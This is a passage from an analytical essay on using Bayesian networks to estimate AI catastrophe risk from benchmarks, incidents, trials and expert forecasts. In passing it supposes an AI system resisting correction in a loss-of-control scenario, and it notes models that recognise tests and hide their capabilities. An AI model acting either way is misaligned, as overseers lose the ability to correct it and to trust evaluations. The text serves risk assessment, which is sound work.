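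The phishing case has attack variables for realistic content, personal targeting, automation and volume. Volume has four states and might depend on the availability of offensive AI tools and the quality of phishing detection. If each of those parents had three states, the probability table for volume would need nine rows and 27 free numbers. The defensive variables are filters, staff training, the time needed to contain an attack, and the safeguards that stop AI models from writing phishing messages. For evidence, the paper draws on work such as a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which a fully automated system persuaded 54% of recipients to click. Human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages persuaded 12%. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

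The case study ends with an illustrative network whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. It does not calculate the probability that AI has crossed the sample threshold, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Their own evidence shows the difficulty. If a filter stops 97.25% of messages and recipients click on 54% of the rest, about 1.5% of attempts succeed. But this assumes that the messages that get past the filter are no more persuasive than the others, that organisations have installed the filter, and that attackers do not adapt to it. Each assumption would need its own evidence. The outcome also no longer matches the original question, because even a perfect prediction of who opens an email would not show whether attackers were outpacing defenders.

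### Does a long list of steps make the answer too low?

Carlsmith's six-step product may be an example of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. One can make almost any event look unlikely by describing it as a long series of necessary steps, because multiplying many probabilities below one gives a small number. People also avoid probabilities close to one, forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, and overlook ways the event could happen without some of the steps.

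The shrinking product is not an error in itself. For any steps S1 to Sn,

P(S1 and S2 and … and Sn) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × … × P(Sn | S1, …, Sn−1).

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of the outcome, however many steps there are. In the example network, the probability of a loss-of-control disaster is 5% if C is true. We could split it into a 50% chance that an AI system resists correction, a 20% chance that it succeeds if it tries, and a 50% chance that people cannot recover if it succeeds. The product is still 5%.

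Forgetting to condition on earlier steps biases the result, as the three-step attack in the previous section showed. Asking for each probability given that the earlier steps have happened corrects this. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise is conditional on misaligned systems having already caused $1 trillion of damage. Someone who estimates it with today's AI systems in mind will probably go too low.

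Missing routes also bias the answer, and a network can include them. For example, people might lose control gradually by becoming dependent on AI systems that never resist correction. If this has an independent 3% chance of happening when C is true, the probability of B given C rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 7.9%. The workshop's complaint about the $1 trillion step also concerns a missing route.

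Experts' reluctance to give high probabilities is harder to fix. Suppose an expert splits the original 5% route by adding five practically certain steps, but never gives any step more than 90%. The estimate falls to 0.05 × 0.9⁵ = 3.0%, even though the expert conditioned correctly and no route is missing. The modeller can leave out nearly certain steps, or ask separately for the probability of the whole sequence and investigate any large difference from the calculated value.

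The same habit exaggerates the risk if the list contains steps needed for survival. Some researchers, including Nate Soares, argue that avoiding an AI catastrophe requires many things to go right. An expert who gives each of six such requirements a 90% chance of being met gets a 47% chance of catastrophe. If all six were practically certain to be met, the true chance would be close to zero.

Reporting the median instead of the mean can produce a similar illusion. When the 2023 MTAIR model replaced Carlsmith's six numbers with increasingly wide distributions, the median chance of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean hardly moved, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The mean is the right figure for a decision based on the overall chance of catastrophe. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the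 others, as seems likely, the mean of the product will be higher than the product of the means.

The objection therefore applies to careless lists, whether they make disaster or survival look unlikely. Conditioning correctly and including alternative routes remove two sources of bias, but people can still shift their estimates towards the middle.

### Is an incomplete network a lower bound?

No network contains every way in which AI could cause a disaster. If a network gives the right probability for the disasters it includes, the true risk is at least as high as its estimate, because counting more kinds of disaster cannot lower the chance of at least one. But if it overestimates that probability, the true risk could be lower than its estimate.

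The table shows the results of testing this on the example network. The added disaster has the same probabilities as B and is independent of A and B once C is fixed. If C is true, the added defence has a 50% chance of being in place, and when in place it cuts the chance of a cyber disaster from 10% to 2%.

| Correction to the example network | At least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| Add the missing disaster | 4.7% |
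| Add the missing defence | 3.0% |
| Add both | 4.0% |
| Lower the prior of C from 20% to 10% | 2.4% |
| Lower the prior of C and add the missing disaster | 3.0% |

The 3.8% figure is a lower bound if the missing disaster is the network's only mistake, but not if the network also omits a strong enough defence or starts from a prior that is too high. In the last row, the network did miss a disaster, as the critics say, but the corrected risk is still lower than the original answer.

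Whether the network is missing a defence depends on what the experts had in mind. If their 10% for a cyber disaster already allowed for defenders with the same AI, adding a defence node and keeping 10% as the probability without defence would count the defence twice. Omitted disasters may also affect the included ones, since a smaller accident might lead governments to restrict AI, making the later disasters in the network less likely than the experts assumed.

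The catch-all nodes in Barrett and Baum's tree make it formally complete, but someone still has to estimate the probability of "other". A systematic search for hazards can reduce how much falls under that heading. Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop paper on open problems describes how Wisakanto and colleagues start from a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, rather than from a few familiar scenarios. Assessors then work forwards from the system's features to possible harms and backwards from harms to features. This makes oversights less likely but doesn't prove that the list of hazards is complete.

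### How finely to divide, and how many networks

Splitting a variable into more states helps when the states carry different risks. Suppose we split C into a moderate capability with a probability of 15% and a high one with a probability of 5%. A cyber disaster (A) has a 5% chance under the moderate capability and 25% under the high one, and a loss-of-control disaster (B) has 2% and 14%. The averages under C are unchanged, so the overall chances stay at 2.8% for A and 1.08% for B. The chance of at least one disaster falls slightly, from 3.8% to 3.7%, but the chance of both nearly doubles, from 0.10% to 0.19%, because the high capability makes both disasters much more likely. Counting the benchmark node, the network now needs eleven numbers instead of seven. The extra estimates are worth the experts' time if someone is planning for compound disasters, but not if they only need the chance of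 at least one.

A node is also worth splitting if different evidence bears on its parts. For example, "AI makes phishing worse" combines the quality of messages, which researchers can test in a laboratory, with the number sent, which they need reports from real networks to estimate. Splitting stops being useful when no one can answer the new questions any better than the old one.

The same considerations apply to whole models. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that current methods cannot handle the number of variables and interactions needed to cover AI risk as a whole. They compare an approach based on detailed scenarios with one based on risk thresholds, and treat the strengths of the two as complementary. In the cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues leave open whether one large network or one for each class of threshold would be better, but they expect early work to use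 small or medium-sized networks for narrow questions. The research group SaferAI likewise built nine separate networks for cyberattacks.

Separate networks let specialists work on the parts they understand and keep an error in one network from spreading to the others. But if one team models A and another models B, each with its own version of C, the networks no longer show that the two disasters share a cause. One team might also update on a new benchmark result that the other misses, leaving them with different views of what AI can do. To combine their work later, the teams need to agree from the start on one definition of C, one prior for it and one time period.

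## Joining benchmarks, incidents, trials and expert judgment

Benchmark scores, incident reports, trial results and expert estimates come in different units, so averaging them makes no sense. To combine them in a Bayesian network, the modeller specifies how probable each piece of evidence would be in each state of the node it bears on. The modeller then adds the evidence as a child of that node, sets it to the observed value, and recalculates the other probabilities.

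For a yes/no node, one number is enough. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In the example network, a high benchmark result (E) has a probability of 0.9 if the capability (C) exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The 20% prior for C corresponds to odds of 0.25. Observing E triples the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Since C is a parent of both disasters, the probability of at least one disaster (H) rises from 3.8% to 6.8%. A low result has a likelihood ratio of one seventh and would lower the probability of C to 3.4% and of H to 1.6%.

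An incident with a probability of 0.09 if C is true and 0.03 if C is false would also raise the probability of C to 43%. The incident is unlikely either way, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters for the update.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a second benchmark, with the same probabilities as E, also gives a high result. If the two results are independent given C, the odds of C triple again and its probability rises from 43% to 69%. If the second benchmark reuses the first one's questions, the first result already determines the second, so the probability of C stays at 43%.

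Most pairs of benchmarks fall somewhere in between, and the modeller can represent what they share with another node. Let M mean that both benchmarks use a flawed test method, which lets a model score well without the capability, perhaps because the answers are on the internet. M has a prior of 25% and is a parent of both results. If C is true, each result has a 90% chance of being high whether or not the method is flawed. If C is false, that chance is 90% with the flaw and 10% without it. The average for a model without the capability is still 30%, so one benchmark alone still raises C to 43%. For two high results,

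P(both high | C) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

P(both high | not C) = 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.21.

The likelihood ratio of the pair is 3.9 instead of 9, and C rises to 49%.

| High results | C if the results are independent | C if they may share a flaw | C if they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 50% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 43% |

When the benchmarks may share a flaw, no number of agreeing results can raise the probability of C above 50%, because a flawed method would produce the same run of high scores. Two high results also raise the probability of the flaw from 25% to 61%. Checking the method would now be far more useful than running a third benchmark. If the check finds no flaw, the probability of C rises to 95%, and if it finds one, the probability falls back to 20%.

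Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If k sources make normally distributed errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

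Counting every group of related sources as one can also be a mistake. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact answer for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as much as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies. Starting from even odds, the final probability is 86%, 74%, 69% or 65%, respectively. They also tested instructing language models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the instruction and moved away from answers that had been almost exactly right. Analysts therefore need to know how reports are related before giving a language model this rule.

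Some working models have a known risk of double counting. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which concerns evidence for consciousness in AI systems, treats indicators as independent once their parent is fixed, though it describes this assumption as unrealistic. The paper argues that passing related indicators through a shared intermediate node limits the damage. This works in the example network. Suppose that several tests measure only whether a model can keep to a long plan, and that this skill has a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.3 if it is false. The tests cannot raise the probability of C above 43%, the value it would have if the analyst were certain that the model had the skill. However, they can still make the analyst far too confident about the skill.

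*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that passing more and more tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. This happens under the paper's conservative assumptions if the assessor gives any weight to the tests being positively correlated. A system that fails independently once in 10,000 uses has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing 100,000 tests in a row, but a much worse system could easily pass them all if they were, in effect, the same test.

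### Evidence that may itself be wrong

Analysts often learn of a benchmark result from the developer's announcement, which may be wrong. A Bayesian network can account for this by giving the result and the announcement separate nodes. *A defense of Columbo (and of the use of Bayesian inference in forensics)* (2010) does this for a witness who reports the colours of balls drawn from an unknown box. The network then updates the probability of each box and the probability that the witness told the truth.

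In the example network, let R be the developer's announcement of a high result, with E as its parent. Suppose the developer always announces a high result when a fair test would give one, and has a 20% chance of announcing one when a fair test would give a low result, perhaps because it reports only the best of several attempts. R then has a probability of 0.92 if C is true and 0.44 if C is false. Its likelihood ratio is 2.1, compared with 3 for E itself, so the announcement raises the probability of C to 34% rather than 43%. Given the announcement, there is a 78% chance that a fair test would have given a high result.

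The same doubt weakens strong evidence much more. Suppose an observation is certain if C is true and has a one-in-a-thousand chance if C is false. Its likelihood ratio is 1,000 when seen directly, but only about 5 when reported by a source with a 20% chance of a false alarm, because if C is false, the report is most likely a false alarm. A dramatic claim from a doubtful source may therefore be no stronger evidence than a couple of ordinary benchmarks.

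The modeller also needs to know what a source means by "80% sure". Suppose an investigator says this about an event with a prior probability of 1%. If the investigator has already allowed for how rare such events are, the final probability is 80%. If the investigator means only that the new evidence is four times as probable if the event happened as if it didn't (80:20), the final probability is 3.9%.

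### Weighing experts against data

The method so far takes the numbers in the tables as given, but experts often supply those numbers, and data may later show they were wrong. *Probabilities from Experts*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, proposes asking experts for counts instead of probabilities. Two cases out of three and 2,000 out of 3,000 both mean about 67%, but a few new observations would outweigh the first answer and have almost no effect on the second. The total number of cases, 3 or 3,000 here, is the equivalent sample size, which is how many observations the expert's opinion counts as.

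If an expert gives probability p with an equivalent sample size of w, and the event then happens in s of n new cases, the updated estimate is

(w × p + s) / (w + n).

This is the beta-binomial model, in which a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about the frequency and the new cases are counts. Suppose an expert's 30% chance that a model without the capability gets a high benchmark result is given the weight of ten observations. If 12 of 20 older models known to lack the capability scored high, the estimate becomes (3 + 12) / 30 = 50%. With a weight of 100, it would be only (30 + 12) / 120 = 35%. A high result would then raise C to 31% with the weight of ten and 39% with the weight of 100, so the choice of weight matters here about as much as the data.

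Results from related models also count for less than results from independent ones. If the 20 older models came from a few developers and their results had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much evidence as three independent models. With the expert's weight at ten, the estimate would rise only to 37%.

In their cyber paper, Jackson and colleagues recommend setting the weight according to the expert's confidence. This is convenient but unreliable, since the expert may be overconfident. *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network* (2007) applies the approach in ecology, combining expert estimates with measurements to assess risks to native fish in an Australian river catchment. A sensible safeguard is to ask the experts in advance for an acceptable range for each probability, and to consult them again if the data push it outside that range.

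When data are incomplete, Jackson and colleagues suggest using expectation-maximisation. Suppose we know a model's benchmark score but not whether it has the capability. The current tables give a model with a high score a 43% chance of having the capability, so the algorithm counts it as 0.43 of a case with the capability and 0.57 of a case without it. After doing this for every model, the algorithm recalculates the tables from the fractional counts and the experts' equivalent observations, then repeats both steps until the tables barely change. The final tables fit the data and the experts' estimates together better than any nearby alternatives do. The algorithm cannot add information about the capability that the scores do not contain.

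Expert judgments often already reflect the data that a modeller wants to add. Touzet and colleagues describe expert judgment as the prior and evaluation results as the data that update it, which works only if the experts' estimates do not already include those results. Suppose an expert has seen the high benchmark score and therefore puts C at 43%. Entering the score as evidence would then raise C to 69%, as if a second, independent benchmark had given the same result. The modeller can either ask the expert for the probability they would have given before seeing the score, or leave the score out of the network.

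Experts' opinions may overlap because they draw on the same information. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine such opinions. If three experts each give an estimate worth ten observations, adding their counts gives 30, but the total is only ten if they all rely on the same ten cases.

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks are easy to repeat and can cover many models, but Jackson and colleagues conclude in their workshop paper that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists. Scores are a poor guide to how often anyone would use the capability, or with what consequences, so the example network has no direct arrow from E to either disaster. In the SaferAI networks, experts link scores to real attacks by translating results on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, into chances of success.

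The workshop's participants also worried about saturation, gaming and models that detect when someone is testing them. Each of these changes the table for E differently.

A benchmark is saturated when most models score near the top. Suppose models with the capability get a high score with probability 0.99, and models without it do so with probability 0.85. A high score then raises the probability of C only from 20% to 23%, but a low score lowers it to 1.6%, so a saturated benchmark may still be useful for ruling a capability out. Gaming also raises the scores of models without the capability, and if the same trick works on several benchmarks, those benchmarks need a shared node like M.

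A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. If this lowers the chance of a high result from 0.9 to 0.5 when C is true, a low result reduces the probability of C only to 15%, instead of 3.4%. Ordinary weaknesses in testing have the same effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will. Small changes in the wording of the prompt can also change scores a lot. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless the evaluators can show that they tried hard to get a high one.

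More realistic tests, such as simulated computer networks that a model has to break into, avoid some of these problems. They are slower and more expensive, and Ziosi and colleagues note that realistic tests in areas such as national security can pose security risks themselves. Better reporting could also help, since a modeller who does not know how many attempts a model had can hardly fill in the table for E. The workshop's participants saw common standards for reporting evaluations as a useful step the field could take soon.

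### Incident reports

Incidents show that something can happen outside a laboratory. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 extortion campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Anthropic reported both incidents.

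Most public records are much less informative about AI. The workshop paper reports that common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities don't usually record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. AI incident databases exist, but Ziosi and colleagues note that participation is voluntary and the databases do not work together. Victims may also keep quiet, and damage estimates vary widely between sources.

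Adding a child node to C shows how incomplete records weaken the evidence. Suppose the probability that an AI system carries out a long intrusion largely unaided during the period is 0.6 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false. With perfect records, finding such a case would raise the probability of C from 20% to 43%, and finding none would lower it to 11%. If the records omit AI's part four times out of five, the probabilities of a recorded case fall to 0.12 and 0.04. Finding one still raises the probability of C to 43%, because the ratio between those two probabilities is unchanged. But finding none lowers it only to 19%, so a lack of recorded AI incidents is almost no evidence against C.

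False reports weaken the positive evidence instead. Security companies have a commercial interest in exaggerating threats, and Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may do so. If there is also a 10% chance of a false report whether or not C is true, a reported case raises the probability of C only to 28%. Ten news stories about one company's report would not raise it further, since they share a source.

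As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attackers who did not use it will be harder to find. The workshop paper concludes that reliable estimates of uplift, or how much more someone can do with AI than without it, may then require trials with recruited participants.

### Controlled trials

A randomised trial measures uplift directly by giving AI to one group and withholding it from another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use leading AI models. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the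 difference was far from statistically significant.

The trial had little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would therefore be wrong to enter the result as "AI gives no uplift".

To use the result, we add a node U for uplift among novices, with the trial's outcome as its child. Suppose U means that the odds triple, and has a prior probability of 50%. A non-significant result has a probability of 0.27 if U is true, and 0.95 if there is no effect, given the usual 5% false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.28, which lowers the probability of U to 22%. If U means only that the odds double, its probability falls to 40%. With the 90% power that Hong and colleagues had planned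 for, the same result would have lowered the probability of a tripling to 10%.

Recording the result only as "not significant" also omits the fact that the group with AI did slightly worse. The counts are about six times as probable if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds of success, even when each hypothesis is given the underlying success rate that best fits the counts. Entering the counts would lower U from 50% to 14%.

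Other results from the trial suggest a smaller benefit. People with AI had numerically higher success rates in four of five tasks and tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A node with states for no uplift, modest uplift and large uplift could reflect these results better than a yes/no node. But the pooled estimate comes from the same participants as the main result, so a modeller who entered both as independent evidence would count those participants twice.

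The trial also gives reason for caution about expert estimates. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. If a modeller had given the 27% forecast the weight of 100 participants, the estimate after the trial would still be 17.5%, more than three times the observed rate. With the weight of ten participants, it would be 7.7%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible because answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills, so they belong in separate nodes. A modeller who used the computer-based result as a direct estimate of practical uplift would probably overestimate that uplift.

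Participants in the laboratory trial used models available between June and August 2025, so the result bears most directly on those models. Uplift from later models needs its own node, with an arrow from U. Newer models are unlikely to be less helpful than older ones, so suppose that later models have a 95% chance of giving large uplift if the 2025 models did, and a 40% chance if they did not. Before the trial, the probability for later models is 68%. The non-significant result lowers it to 52%, a smaller drop than for the 2025 models, which fall from 50% to 22%. A significant positive result would have raised the probability for later models to 91%.

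Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices may get better at using AI, and future systems may have better tools. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the process into separate, partly simplified tasks. But the models had their safety classifiers switched off, so users of a protected model might get less help than the participants did. The 40% chance that later models give large uplift where the 2025 models did not is a guess, which only a trial with newer models could replace with data. This guess affects the final 52% more than the trial does.

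## Setting priors for events that have never happened

The example network gives the capability (C) a prior of 20%, and the calculations so far took that number as given. Historical frequency is the obvious source of a prior, but it is zero for a disaster that has never happened. If a modeller entered zero, Bayes' rule would keep the probability at zero whatever the evidence. A record with no occurrences is also consistent with many rates above zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the example of an event with a 0.5% chance per trial, which still has a 0.67% chance of never occurring in 1,000 trials. Ten years without a disaster rule out far less, since even a disaster with a 25% chance each year would have about a one in 18 chance of not occurring in that time.

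Modellers can instead base the prior on forecasts or on a reference class, which is a set of similar events with a longer record, or they can use a vague distribution that spreads probability over all possible rates. The beta-binomial rule from the previous section then updates the prior using the years in which the event did not happen.

### Ten quiet years

A beta distribution for the yearly rate, written Beta(a, b), has an average of a / (a + b) and the weight of a + b years of observation. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is

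a / (a + b + n).

| Prior | Opinion before the ten quiet years | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% a year, worth two years of data | 8.3% | 48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% a year, worth one year | 4.5% | 29% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% a year, worth ten years | 0.5% | 4.1% |

The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near the two ends. Both start from a 50% chance of disaster in any given year, although statisticians call them "noninformative", and ten observations are too few to undo this. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) asks why two priors that are both meant to represent ignorance should give different answers from the same data. The uniform prior's answer also depends on the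 unit of time. If the modeller treats the past decade as one ten-year trial instead of ten yearly ones, the estimated chance of a disaster in the next decade is 33%, not 48%.

The third prior might come from someone who thinks comparable technologies cause such a disaster about once a century. It relies more on opinion than the other two, but the opinion is explicit, so readers can challenge it.

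All three priors assume that the disaster is possible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses an alternative, which splits the prior probability equally among "never happens", "always happens" and an unknown rate with a uniform prior. Ten years without an event rule out "always" and make "never" 11 times as probable as the unknown rate. The chance of an event in the next year is then 1/12 × 1/12, or 0.7%. This prior makes sense for a possible law of nature but is harder to defend for a cyber disaster, since security researchers can already describe how one might happen.

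The quiet years also have to resemble the years ahead. If the capability (C) didn't exist during the decade, those years are evidence only about the row of A's table where C is false. Suppose the example network covers one year and the 1% in that row has the weight of ten observations. Ten quiet years lower the row to 0.5%, but the overall probability of a cyber disaster (A) falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%, because most of the risk comes from cases where the capability exists. A modeller who gave the overall 2.8% the same weight and updated it directly would get 1.4%. That would treat a record from before the capability existed as evidence that the capability is safe.

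### Choosing a reference class

Analysts can disagree about which past events count as similar. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Neither reference class contains an AI catastrophe, so we cannot use past events to determine which is better.

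After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median forecast for AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The answer to one of the best short-term questions the participants found, due in 2030, was expected to close only about 5% of this gap. The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% and 40%.

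A narrower event is often easier to relate to past cases. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated the annual risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI models gained several specified capabilities. These estimates are nearly what a table like A's requires, although the baseline is not quite the same as the probability without those capabilities.

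### Why published estimates are so far apart

Figures for AI catastrophe published in 2026 from two large groups of experts look incompatible. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the first group, a standing panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, 272 experts in a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The study surveyed them in three rounds in late 2025 and showed them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds.

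| Respondents | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel's experts (median) | AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Same experts (median) | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
| MIT and Queensland experts (mean) | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm, from one named AI risk | At least 10% by 2030 for 18 of 24 risks |
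| Concerned participants, 2023 (median) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% by 2100 |
| Sceptical participants, 2023 (median) | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% by 2100 |

The highest figure in the MIT and Queensland study, 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, is about 70 times the forecasting panel's 0.3% for nearly the same period. Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. The panel's event requires more than 800 million deaths, while financial losses alone can meet the study's definition. The panel gave this event a 2% chance by 2050, but gave the smaller event in the table a 62% chance. It also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens by 2050. Multiplying 62% by one in four gives about 16% by 2031, roughly 50 times the 0.3%. This comparison overstates the effect of the definition, since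 an accident with 50 deaths would count as the panel's smaller event but falls far short of the study's threshold of a million deaths.

Experts in the MIT and Queensland study might also have counted steady losses as a catastrophe. They estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur from a given risk over five years. The question, which MIT FutureTech published with the full severity scale, did not require the harm to come from a single event. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and five such years would total more than $100 billion. Not all of that crime involves AI, but an expert who added up losses could reach the top of the scale without imagining any disaster.

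The 21.5% estimate is also for business as usual, with no new safeguards aimed at AI. The same experts estimated 12% if governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures. The forecasting panel's 0.3% isn't conditional on either scenario, so it should already reflect whatever safeguards the panel expected.

The question format may have raised the answers further. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so anyone who had no idea and spread them evenly would have given catastrophe 20%. The study averaged the answers, while the forecasting panel reported medians. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and two say 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is 20%.

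Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Each expert rated only risks within their own field, which left between 34 and 163 answers per risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the estimates. In the 2023 project, two groups answering the same question differed by a factor of more than 160, although the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed. For the smaller event in the table, the forecasting panel's superforecasters gave 70%, close to the experts' 62%.

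Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so the gap between 0.3% and 21.5% can't be divided exactly among them. If the definition mattered as much as the panel's answers suggest, the definition and the business-as-usual assumption could together explain the whole gap. If the definition mattered less, format and selection would have to explain a several-fold difference. Either way, it would be a mistake to average the two figures or treat them as rival estimates of the same quantity.

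Summaries of a forecast can easily obscure which outcomes it covers. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although a large enough financial loss would count even if nobody died. A modeller should therefore check the original question and use its answer only if the event matches the node.

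The concerned and the sceptical would still disagree if they used the same definitions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful to governments. The spread in forecasts from 0.12% to 20% supports that view for extinction, but it is a weaker argument against priors for capabilities or smaller disasters, for which forecasters have more relevant evidence.

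### Automated forecasts

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that publishes the median forecast of four of the most capable AI models. It started with two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra) and two from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Fable 5.1). According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), AIRO repeats its questions weekly, and each model does its own web research before submitting probabilities, a short rationale and its main sources.

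The main questions concern an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Period | Caused by AI (AIRO) | Caused by AI (expert panel) | Any cause (AIRO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | not given | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), so replacing one model could move the median noticeably without any new information about the risk.

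AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk for scores higher or lower than expected. If the score reached the level each model gave it a one-in-four chance of exceeding, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

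The expert panel's conditional forecasts vary far more, from 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow to 1% if it is rapid. The two results are compatible because a score six months from now is only an indicator of what AI will be able to do in 2030. In the example network, learning that the benchmark result is high (E) multiplies the probability of at least one disaster by 1.8, while learning that C is true multiplies it by 3.8.

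### What a good forecasting record shows

AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, that the forecasters had worked largely alone, and that the questions included few new situations with little data. A newer comparison with current human forecasts, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be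 statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points.

Some of the leading systems in these tests use research pipelines that AIRO does not, so their record is only indirect evidence about its four models. Even if the systems matched exactly, the record would be weak evidence about rare disasters, because a forecaster could underestimate every rare event by a factor of ten and barely drop in the rankings. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 1%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 1% raises the average score by only 0.00008. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% raises it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much.

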